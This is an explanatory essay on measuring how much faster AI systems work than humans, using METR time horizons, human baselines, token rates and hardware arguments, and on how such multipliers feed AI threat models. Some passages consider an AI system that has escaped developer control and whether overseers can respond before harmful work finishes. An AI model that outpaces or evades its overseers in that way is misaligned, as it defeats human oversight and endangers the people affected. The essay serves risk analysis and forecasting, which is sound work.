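# How much faster than humans AI systems work, and what that means for threat models

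## What "faster than a human" can mean

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm assume that AI systems think or work some number of times faster than people. Claims about how quickly AI systems could take over AI research, how long an automated cyberattack would last, and whether anyone could stop a system that had escaped its developer's control rely on this assumption. Published figures range from about human speed to 10,000 times that, and writers on what is possible in principle go to a million times and beyond. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because writers use "times faster than a human" to describe different measurements.

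### Tokens, models, agents and copies

A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. The model writes tokens in order, each depending on those before it. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which takes time even though the user may see little of it.

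A model on its own only turns text into more text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of larger AI systems, and defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent is usually a model running in a loop. The model writes an instruction to a tool such as a browser or command line, waits for the result, reads it, and writes the next instruction. The waiting counts towards the agent's working time, however fast the model writes.

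Anyone with a model's files and enough computers can also run many copies of it at once, each working on its own task. Running more copies increases total output but doesn't speed up any single chain of thought.

### Four quantities

An example with invented numbers shows how much the measurements can differ. A policy analyst takes seven hours to produce a 2,000-word research brief on flood insurance, including finding and reading sources, drafting, and correcting. An AI agent gets the same assignment.

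Generation speed is the number of tokens per second that one running copy of a model produces. A copy that produces 80 tokens a second writes 60 words a second, or 3,600 words a minute. The analyst types 40 words a minute, so the copy writes 90 times as fast as the analyst types. But typing takes up only 50 minutes of the analyst's seven hours, so the model might reasonably be compared with the speed at which the analyst thinks instead. The thinking-speed multiplier is the model's generation speed divided by an assumed human rate of thought in the same units. Typing speed doesn't measure the rate of thought, so the multiplier depends on the rate the estimator assumes.

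The time to finish the task depends on more than generation speed. At 80 tokens a second, the agent would take a little over half a minute to write the finished brief of about 2,700 tokens. But it also writes a plan, search queries, notes and discarded drafts, 48,000 tokens in all, which take ten minutes. It spends another eleven minutes waiting for search engines and web pages. The total is 21 minutes against the analyst's 420. The raw time ratio, which is the human time for a task divided by the AI system's running time, is therefore 20. This ratio doesn't reflect the quality of the brief or include any time that somebody then spends checking and repairing it. Doubling the generation speed would raise the ratio only to about 26, because the writing would take five minutes but the waiting would still take eleven.

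If 100 copies each write a different brief, they do 700 hours of the analyst's work in 21 minutes. The analyst finishes a twentieth of one brief in that time, so the copies' total output is 2,000 times the analyst's. The flood insurance brief alone still takes 21 minutes, unless several copies can work on different parts of it at the same time.

*Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares one fast worker with many ordinary ones, using the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group also has to spend time communicating, which a single fast worker avoids.

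Finally, "faster" can refer to the calendar time a project takes. Suppose the brief is for a committee and the project takes ten working days: one to write the brief, three for an outside expert to comment, one for the analyst to revise it, and five until the committee meets. The agent cuts the first day to 21 minutes but doesn't shorten the other nine. The project then takes just over nine days, a speed-up of 1.1. Even if the agent wrote the brief instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.11.

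So the same machine, doing the same kind of work, is 90, 20, 2,000 or 1.1 times as fast as the analyst. Each figure is correct, and a writer could put any of them in a headline.

### Where speed enters a threat model

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, how fast, and what could stop it. AI developers use threat models to decide which abilities to test their models for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which describes threat modelling as a structured process of identifying how various actors could use the most advanced AI to cause specific catastrophic outcomes.

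That wording assumes an actor. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that some risks from AI have no clear threat actor behind them. Chin reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "risk modelling" instead, partly because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The definition above uses "who or what" to cover both a criminal who uses a model and a system that nobody is directing.

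Chin describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This chain puts the steps in order but doesn't specify how long each one takes. The EU code lists "high velocity" among the features of systemic risks, but a modeller still has to specify which step is fast and what it is fast compared with.

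Speed can matter in three places.

"Faster than a human" can mean that the harmful work is done sooner. If a plan needs 400 hours of skilled computer work, all in sequence, a person working 40 hours a week would finish it in ten weeks. A system with a raw time ratio of 20 would finish it in 20 hours, if it can do the work at all. If the plan also requires a delivery that takes a week, the delivery still takes a week, and the ratio is a poor guide to when the harm arrives.

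Speed also affects how much work gets done in a given period, though running more copies can have the same effect. Fifty copies working at a human pace do as much in a month as one copy working fifty times faster, if the work divides cleanly and the copies lose no time coordinating. Scenarios in which AI systems take over AI research, such as *AI 2027*, depend heavily on how much research gets done in a year.

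"Faster than a human" can also mean that an AI system finishes harmful work before people can respond. Response time is the time that defenders or overseers need to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. This depends on how long the harmful work and the response take, not on how long a human attacker would have taken. If overseers need 24 hours, they can interrupt a job that takes 30 hours but not one that takes 20. Cutting the 20 hours to two does not change whether they respond in time, although it may change how much else happens before they do.

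Organisations can be much slower than the people in them. Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but only because the company spent months or years beforehand working out its procedures and putting somebody in the shop. A threat model therefore has to specify whether the response already exists or people would have to invent it after the trouble began, because the same institution may need minutes in the first case and months in the second.

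### The published multipliers

Bostrom introduced the term "speed superintelligence" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (passage reproduced in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024).

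In these examples, the whole mind speeds up by a single factor, including reading, reasoning and remembering, so the outside world appears to slow down by that factor. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup and the fast mind watching it fall for several hours. (A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so at 10,000 times it would seem to take a little over one hour.) He picks a factor to work out what life at that speed would be like, not to estimate how fast any machine will run.

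Even so, the comparison depends on how many hours the human works and which human is meant. Eight hours multiplied by a million is eight million hours. That is about 900 years of thinking without sleep, close to Bostrom's millennium, but 4,000 years of work for someone who puts in 2,000 hours a year. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases Bostrom's "human intellect" as "a typical human mind", but a typical person and a specialist may take very different amounts of time to do the same job.

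Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes something closer to existing technology in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The future "powerful AI" he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed".

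Amodei explains the range in a footnote. AI systems at the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, which he puts at 10 to 100 times the human pace. These figures imply a person who takes 20 seconds to about three minutes to read a page, and about three minutes to half an hour to write one. He adds that larger models tend to run slower and more powerful chips tend to run them faster, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

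Amodei distinguishes this number from the number of copies, which he puts in the millions, and from the pace of whole projects. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to follow one another, so a major project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. For major tools of biology, such as CRISPR gene editing, he guesses that discoveries could come ten times as often or more. He bases that guess on what a larger supply of talented researchers could do, not on how fast a model reads, so the essay uses the figure of ten in two different senses.

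In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in late January 2026, Amodei repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks the reader to imagine the national security adviser of a major state learning that a country of 50 million geniuses has appeared somewhere in the world. Because AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", he writes, the new country has a time advantage: "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten". The essay does not explain how hundreds of times faster becomes ten actions to one. The passage is still a threat assessment, in which speed lets the new country make decisions faster than every other country.

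The figure of 10,000 comes from Bostrom's thought experiment and also from *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page compares transistors with neurons, and the comparison concerns what physics permits.

Bostrom's multiplier describes the speed of a single mind, Amodei's range describes how fast one copy reads and writes, and the hardware figure describes components. None of these published numbers measures the time from assignment to finished work, as in the flood insurance brief, or the calendar time of a project, although people often use them to draw conclusions about both.

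### From a multiplier to a conclusion

The estimate takes several steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. The estimator starts with a human baseline, which is the time a specified kind of person needs for a specified task, and records the method that produced the figure. The next step is to convert generation speed into a thinking-speed multiplier and state the assumed human rate of thought. Cost comes after that, because a fast copy may be too expensive to run in large numbers.

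The estimator then replaces the conversion with timings of whole tasks, wherever these exist. Adding the time spent on failed attempts, checking and repair turns the raw time ratio into a net one, which is human time divided by the full time to an acceptable result. The estimator then includes the steps that AI does not speed up, to get from an estimate for the task to one for the project. Only then should the number go into a scenario, alongside the response time of the people who might intervene. The last step is a sensitivity analysis, in which the estimator varies the inputs one at a time to see which ones change the conclusion. The speed multiplier may not be among them.

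## Setting the human baseline

Every speed ratio is a human time divided by a machine time. A log file records the machine time to the second. The human time depends on who does the work, which of their hours count, what tools they use and how good the result has to be. Different defensible answers to these questions can change the ratio tenfold.

### Whose time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports how long two kinds of skilled worker took on the same software problems. The problems were recent ones from a project at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The project's maintainers, who look after its code, fixed them as part of their normal work. METR also gave the same problems to outside contractors, professionals who were new to the code. Maintainers scored the results as they would a colleague's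 work: 1 for a fix they could use as it stood, 0.75 if it had cosmetic faults, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's mark | Contractor's time ÷ maintainer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program stops with a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 |
| A statistical routine omits a weighting step | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 |
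| One half of a two-part request (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 |
| Ten files need simple comments | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Only these four problems have times for both groups, so the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor on the weighting problem still had no usable fix after 113 minutes. But the gap is large in every row. The contractors were not beginners, but they often lacked knowledge of the project's particular tools and techniques, which the maintainers had learned long before the timed work began.

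Suppose an AI agent successfully fixes a fault in four minutes. A maintainer would have needed 20 minutes and a contractor 200, a tenfold gap that is within METR's range. For the same run, the agent's raw time ratio is 5 against the maintainer and 50 against the contractor.

The right baseline depends on whom the AI system would replace in the scenario. If an AI company hands its engineers' work to agents, the people replaced know the code, so the right figure is 5. An attacker who breaks into an unfamiliar network is skilled but knows little about that network, so the contractor is a better baseline. A forecast of automated AI research that used the contractor's time would overstate the speedup on each task by a factor of ten.

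A human baseline needs to specify familiarity with the project as well as expertise, because the two can affect completion times in opposite directions. Kwa and colleagues think METR's contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens their times, but know much less about the work than an average employee would, which lengthens them.

### Which hours, with what tools, to what standard

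A person's working time excludes nights, weekends and other duties, while elapsed time includes them. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as about 167 hours. An agent that also needed 167 hours, but ran without a break, would finish in about a week. That is more than four times sooner by the calendar, even though the working time is the same. Working time is the better baseline for comparing amounts of labour, but threat models that estimate when an attack will be ready require elapsed time.

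The human baseline also depends on the tools people use. On most of its tasks, METR discarded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. It allowed such tools on RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems in machine learning, and warns that the human scores there may be too high as a result. A baseline of people working without AI is suitable for measuring what AI adds to human work, but not for judging how much more dangerous an autonomous agent would be than a criminal who already has a chatbot.

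Finally, the person and the machine have to meet the same standard. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. If the human time is for a fix that maintainers would accept and the machine time is for one that only has to pass the tests, the ratio compares work done to different standards. The choice of judge also matters. When two maintainers scored the same fixes in the earlier experiment, their marks correlated at 88 to 91 per cent, against 50 to 60 per cent for contractors.

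### How METR times people

The most direct way to measure how long a task takes people is to watch them do it. METR does this to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. For the original 2025 study, METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The tasks ranged from choosing the right file, which took a second or two, to 30-hour projects. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, did the longer tasks. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and voices, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.

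METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Human times for a task tend to have a long tail of slow attempts, and the geometric mean gives those attempts less weight. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts AI success better than the ordinary average does.

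RE-Bench instead gave people a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. METR sets the threshold for AI at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Because the time was fixed, it doesn't measure how quickly a person could have reached that score.

METR leaves out people who fail a task when it calculates how long the task takes humans. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in three and five hours, and the other three give up after six. METR would rate the task at just under four hours, even though most of the group worked longer than that without finishing. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for excluding failures. First, estimating how success rises with time on every task would take far more attempts than they could collect. Second, many failures had causes that don't apply to a model. Some people got bored or lacked particular expertise, and the pay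 scheme rewarded guessing or quitting early to move on to an easier task.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes ratings too short, especially for long tasks, which people often fail more than half the time. The size of the error is hard to know. When METR counted human failures the way it counts a model's, its skilled professionals had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low.

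*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how much a model's measured horizon depends on the human baseline. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate crosses the human rate. With METR's human results as they stand, Claude Opus 4.5 has an absurd horizon of 444 billion minutes. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

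METR staff watched 50 screen recordings of timed tasks and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known. The sample is small, and separating reading from work requires judgment. METR's normal set-up can add tens of seconds, so for its shortest tasks it used a separate program that stops the clock as soon as the person answers.

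Human time is a weak guide to difficulty for short tasks, perhaps partly because people need a fixed amount of time to read the instructions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, though it rose steadily outside that range. More broadly, Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that some work would take people an extremely long time and AI systems very little, while the reverse is true of some simple spatial puzzles.

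Few measurements of human times exist for the longest tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number rated at eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The rest are estimates based on things like expert judgement, trial runs by testers and the times for similar tasks. The same update changed the human time estimates of 26 existing tasks. Any multi-day human time taken from this collection is probably an estimate.

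### What a time horizon of 16 hours means

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can keep working or how fast it works.

The formula makes this plain. For each model METR fits a curve that is equivalent to

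p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The model's own running time doesn't appear anywhere. Two models could both have a horizon of 16 hours while one took 40 minutes over a 16-hour task and the other took eight hours. Their raw time ratios would be 24 and 2.

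A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on 16-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A raw ratio of human time to AI time makes sense only for successful attempts. The horizon also refers to the length of a single task, not the combined length of many small ones. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up.

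METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary widely with the model's host and the agent's setup. It says only that agents are "typically several times faster" than humans on tasks they complete. It attributes this largely to agents taking fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Many also write code much faster than people do. METR also says that the roughly 1,000 runs in a full evaluation should in theory finish in about a day. Because the runs overlap, this suggests that no single run lasts much longer than a day, but it doesn't show how long a typical run takes.

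Even a rough figure like "several times faster" depends on which human is the baseline. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. On problems like those in the maintainers' project, an agent five times as fast as a contractor might be no faster than a maintainer. The gap between contractor and maintainer should be smaller on METR's main tasks, which it designs to need little background knowledge.

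### Reports and guesses

When nobody has timed the work, the best substitute is often to ask the people who did it how long it took. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, relies on times that experts reported for their own work. A second expert can check whether a reported time is plausible, which should catch large errors, but people still forget false starts, count interruptions or round to the nearest hour. In METR's trial, open-source developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

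Experts' estimates of how long someone else's work will take can be even less accurate. The specialists who prepared SWE-bench Verified sorted its faults by how long they thought an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt four faults from the "under 15 minutes" group, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 32.9 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes that METR had assigned to the group. Two faults in the one-to-four-hour group took an average of 131.6 minutes, much closer to the assigned 120. Some of the error on the easy faults arose because the contractors lacked the familiarity with the code that the specialists had assumed.

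Errors like these don't cancel out, because the guesses were too low mainly for easy faults, the ones weaker models can fix. This made the weaker models' time horizons too short and later progress look steeper. The horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks.

### Estimates made by a model

Asking a language model to estimate how long work would take a human is practical even when timing people doing that work is not. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to make two estimates for each of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations: how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent getting it done with Claude, including reading, thinking and checking.

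By these estimates, the tasks would take 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80 per cent. The work therefore took about a fifth of the time, a ratio of about 5. The saving varied a lot by task. It was 20 per cent for checking diagnostic images (a ratio of 1.25) and about 95 per cent for compiling information from reports (a ratio of 20). At the extreme, Claude estimated that curriculum planning would take 4.5 hours without AI, and users finished it in 11 minutes, a ratio of nearly 25.

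These ratios divide by the user's time, not Claude's running time, so they aren't raw time ratios. They aren't full net ratios either, because Claude has no access to work done after the conversation ends, and Anthropic says that checking and polishing done then would shrink the savings. The human baseline also differs from METR's. Anthropic told Claude to assume a professional with "all relevant context and background information", which describes a maintainer much better than a contractor. Combining Anthropic's human times with METR's in one calculation would therefore mix two kinds of worker.

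In one of two tests of the estimates, Anthropic reworded the instructions, for instance by asking about a "skilled professional" instead of an "employee with appropriate skills", and tried each wording on 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at between 0.89 and 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that the estimates are not very sensitive to wording, but they could still be inaccurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

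The harder test used 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a program in which teams log their work, where developers had recorded both their estimates and the time they spent. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates ranked the tasks perfectly by length. The developers scored 0.50 and Claude 0.44, even though Claude saw only each task's title and description. Anthropic calls Claude's result only slightly worse, but the developers' lead was wider, at 0.67 to 0.46, on a measure that also counts the size of the differences. Giving Claude ten worked examples barely helped, raising the second score to 0.48 but lowering the first to 0.39.

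Neither correlation measures whether the estimated times are right on average. If Claude doubled every estimate of time without AI, both correlations would stay the same and every speed ratio would double. Anthropic found that Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. That would exaggerate the speed-up on short tasks and could hide some of it on long ones. The JIRA test also covered only software tasks and checked only the estimates of time without AI. Anthropic had no real-world record of how long its users had spent, so the estimates of time with AI remain unchecked.

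METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses the same ratio, calculated for each person and day. The user's time is harder to reconstruct there because when one agent starts another, its messages can look as if a person typed them. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mix-ups.

Anthropic's follow-up also assessed whether Claude had succeeded at each task. Claude saved more time on complex tasks but also failed at them more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company cut its forecast of the economic gains by roughly half.

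## Converting generation speed into human thinking speed

Timing people and AI systems on the same task gives the most useful speed ratio, but those timings are often unavailable. Forecasters can't time models that don't exist yet, and METR doesn't publish exact running times for existing models. Many estimates therefore divide the speed at which a model writes by the speed at which people think, although only the first is easy to measure.

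### The calculation

Once the estimator has measured the generation speed and chosen a human rate of thought, the thinking-speed multiplier, M, is

M = 60 × s × w / h

where s is the generation speed in tokens per second, w is the number of words per token (about 0.75) and h is the human rate in words per minute. The 60 converts seconds to minutes.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used this method in 2023 to forecast what language models would be like in 2030. For the first step, he and Lev McKinney, who ran the tests, had each model count up from 1. They timed runs of 100 tokens, 200 tokens, and so on up to 1,900. To exclude the delay before the first token, they fitted a straight line to the times and took the speed from its slope. In early April 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, or about eight a second. GPT-3.5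 Turbo, an older and faster model, produced 1,641 a minute.

Steinhardt chose 380 words a minute as the human thinking speed. At four tokens to three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute. GPT-4 was therefore close to human speed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was about three times as fast.

These speeds are now out of date, and they were changing quickly even then. By the time Steinhardt published, GPT-4 had reached about 12 tokens a second, which raised its multiplier to 1.4. A version that OpenAI released that November ran at about 50 tokens a second at first and later at about 20, so the same model's multiplier fell from 6 to 2.4. Converting a speed today requires a new measurement, labelled with its date and provider.

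Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed. He gave a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 0.5 and a one-in-four chance that it would be above 20, and added that this range was probably too narrow. He expected commercial pressure to make models faster, but he also expected them to grow, and larger models run more slowly. In one family of open models that he tested, a model ten times the size ran at about a quarter of the speed. He settled on five because he thought further increases would bring diminishing practical benefits from roughly that point. (He also gives a figure of 125 times, for an operator who runs fewer copies in order to make each one faster.)

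Converted to tokens, Steinhardt's forecast has a median of about 42 a second, and its middle half runs from about 4 to 170. A model that writes 100 tokens a second has a multiplier of 12 on his scale, well above the median but inside that range.

Converting between words and tokens also adds some error. Steinhardt used OpenAI's ratio of four tokens to three words but suspected that three to two, or even two to one, was more realistic, partly because models tend to use complicated words. At 100 tokens a second, his two alternatives would lower the multiplier from 12 to 10.5 or 7.9. The choice of human rate can change the multiplier far more.

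### How fast do people think?

Steinhardt collected human rates from published research. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300 and can follow recorded speech played at about 400. For inner speech, he found two figures, 380 and 4,200 words a minute. The *Compute Forecast* that accompanies the AI 2027 scenario describes AI systems of late 2027 running at "50x human thinking speed (500 words per second)", which implies that humans think at ten words a second, or 600 a minute.

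The table applies each rate to a model that writes 100 tokens a second, which is 4,500 words a minute. The 100 is a round number for illustration, not a measurement of any particular model.

| Human rate | Words a minute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 28 |
| Reading | 300 | 15 |
| Inner speech, in clipped phrases | 380 | 12 |
| Following speeded-up speech | 400 | 11 |
| AI 2027's rate of thought | 600 | 7.5 |
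| Inner speech, expanded into full statements | 4,200 | 1.1 |

Every row describes the same machine, but its speed ranges from about level with a person's to 28 times as fast, depending on the rate assumed for human thinking. AI 2027's own figure also depends on that rate. A system that writes 500 words a second is 50 times human speed by the scenario's rate, 79 times by Steinhardt's and 7 times by the rate in the last row.

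Steinhardt chose 380 words per minute because most of his figures fall between 300 and 400. That is a sensible way to pick a round number, but it isn't strong evidence of how fast people think. Reading and listening rates measure how fast people take in words someone else chose. Working out what to say, or whether an argument is right, may go at a very different pace.

The figures for inner speech at least come from people solving problems. In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Korba (1990, though Steinhardt's forecast dates it to 2016) had people solve verbal problems silently while electrodes picked up the faint muscle activity that accompanies silent speech. Afterwards the participants reported the words that had gone through their heads, which were fragments, and then expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The rate is 380 words a minute counting the fragments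 and over 4,000 counting the full statements. In three seconds of thought, that comes to 19 words of fragments or 210 words of full statement.

The figure of 4,200 words per minute measures how much explanation a person can give for a minute of thought. Nobody in the experiment went through that many words in a minute, and people asked to explain themselves may add steps they never took. The lower figure has problems too, because it depends on people remembering and reporting their fragments accurately, although Korba did compare the reports with the muscle recordings.

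People form full sentences in their heads far more slowly than 4,200 words a minute. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, a difference they attributed to the time it takes to move the mouth and tongue. The sample was small, the participants timed themselves, and they had no problem to solve, but the result suggests that a person who thinks in full sentences belongs near the top of the table, with a multiplier somewhat below 28.

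The 4,200 figure is still useful because many models reason in full sentences, writing out steps that a person would skip. If a person covers in three seconds what takes 210 words to explain, a model that writes all 210 at 75 words a second needs 2.8 seconds and is barely faster. A model that reasoned in fragments as terse as a person's would need a quarter of a second. Steinhardt makes the related point that models get less done per word than people do. He thought further training could make models less wordy but was unsure whether they could become as terse as human thought. He also noted that word counts can understate a model's advantage, because some of what models write, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person far longer to produce than its length suggests.

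### Ten bits a second

Speed can also be measured in information, which might avoid the trouble with words. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about ten bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. Its first example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits a second.

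Other activities give similar rates. One record-setting competitor studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second. A record-holder in card memorisation learned the order of a shuffled pack at about 18 bits a second. In the game Twenty Questions, a player picks one of about a million things within a few seconds, a rate of ten bits a second or less.

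The same arithmetic gives 375 bits a second for a model that writes 75 words a second, so the model appears to be about 38 times as fast as a person. Converting words to bits doesn't change the comparison with typing, since the model writes 4,500 words a minute and the typist writes 120, which is already a ratio of about 38. The multiplier also still depends on which human activity is chosen. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, which would lower the multiplier to between 8 and 13.

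The ten bits help the estimator decide which of the model's words matter. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that they cover only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. Which key the typist presses counts, but pressing it a little harder or blinking doesn't. By that standard, much of a model's reasoning wouldn't count. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second and then answers yes or no. It has taken 100 seconds to deliver one bit. A person who reaches the same answer in 20 seconds is five times as fast, even though the model produced text at hundreds of bits a second.

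Zheng and Meister expect machines to become much faster than people. They imagine roads rebuilt one day for vehicles "with cognition at kilobits/s", at least 100 times the human rate, but they don't derive that figure. They also mention that tournaments of the strategy game StarCraft let programs play against people only if the organisers limit the programs to a rate of actions that people can sustain. Raw speed is a direct advantage in a game like this, which has a few well-defined moves.

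### Tokens per task

A multiplier compares two rates of thought and leaves out how much thought each side needs. To get from speed to finishing time, the estimator has to know how many tokens the model uses:

R = H / (N/s + W)

Here R is the raw time ratio and H is the human time for the task in seconds. N is the number of tokens the model writes one after another, s is its generation speed, and W is the time it spends waiting for tools. If several copies work side by side, N is the count for the copy that takes longest. Reading text adds much less time than writing it, because the model can process a whole passage in parallel.

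An engineer who fixes a software fault in an hour does 30,000 tokens' worth of thinking on Steinhardt's scale. The table shows what happens when a model that writes 100 tokens a second fixes the same fault, excluding any waiting.

| Tokens the model writes | Time | Raw time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5 minutes | 12 |
| 120,000 | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 360,000 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 2,600,000 | 7 hours 13 minutes | 0.14 |

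The thinking-speed multiplier is 12 in every row, but it equals the raw time ratio only when the model uses exactly as many tokens as the engineer's hour is assumed to contain.

The token total in the last row is realistic. One leading agent of 2024 used a median of 2.6 million tokens per SWE-bench fault, and more than 11.8 million for one fault in ten. These totals almost certainly include text the agent read, and perhaps parallel attempts, so it may have taken less than seven hours. With totals this large, an estimator can't convert generation speed into finishing time without knowing what the tokens were for.

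The correction can also favour the model. The agent that wrote the flood insurance brief has a multiplier of about 9.5 on Steinhardt's scale, but its raw time ratio was 20. At Steinhardt's rate, the analyst's seven hours equal 210,000 tokens of thought, and the agent wrote only 48,000. An agent can exceed its multiplier by a wide margin if it already has the background knowledge or writes a passage once instead of redrafting it.

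The formula for R doesn't include the human rate of thought. If we leave out waiting, R is the multiplier times the ratio of human tokens to model tokens. The assumed human rate divides the multiplier and multiplies the ratio, so it cancels. An estimator who has a human time and a token count therefore doesn't need to settle whether people think at 160 words a minute or 4,200. The conversion is useful mainly when either the human time or the token count is missing.

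Forecasts of generation speed need the same care, because faster models may also reason at greater length. In 2023 Steinhardt could treat reasoning as short because models got stuck after a few thousand tokens. Models that can usefully reason for much longer often do, and a new model that writes twice as fast but uses twice as many tokens to reason finishes no sooner than the old one. Steinhardt's forecast of five times human speed could therefore come true in tokens per second without AI finishing any hard task five times faster. He also warned readers to picture a sped-up worker with an odd mix of skills rather than a sped-up human.

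### The argument from hardware

The multiplier of 10,000 comes instead from a comparison of transistors and neurons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while an unusually fast neuron fires about 100 times. They suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one firing. A chip that performs a billion sequential operations a second could then do the work of a million sequential firings a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They conclude that a machine could run human-quality thought 10,000 times as fast as a brain.

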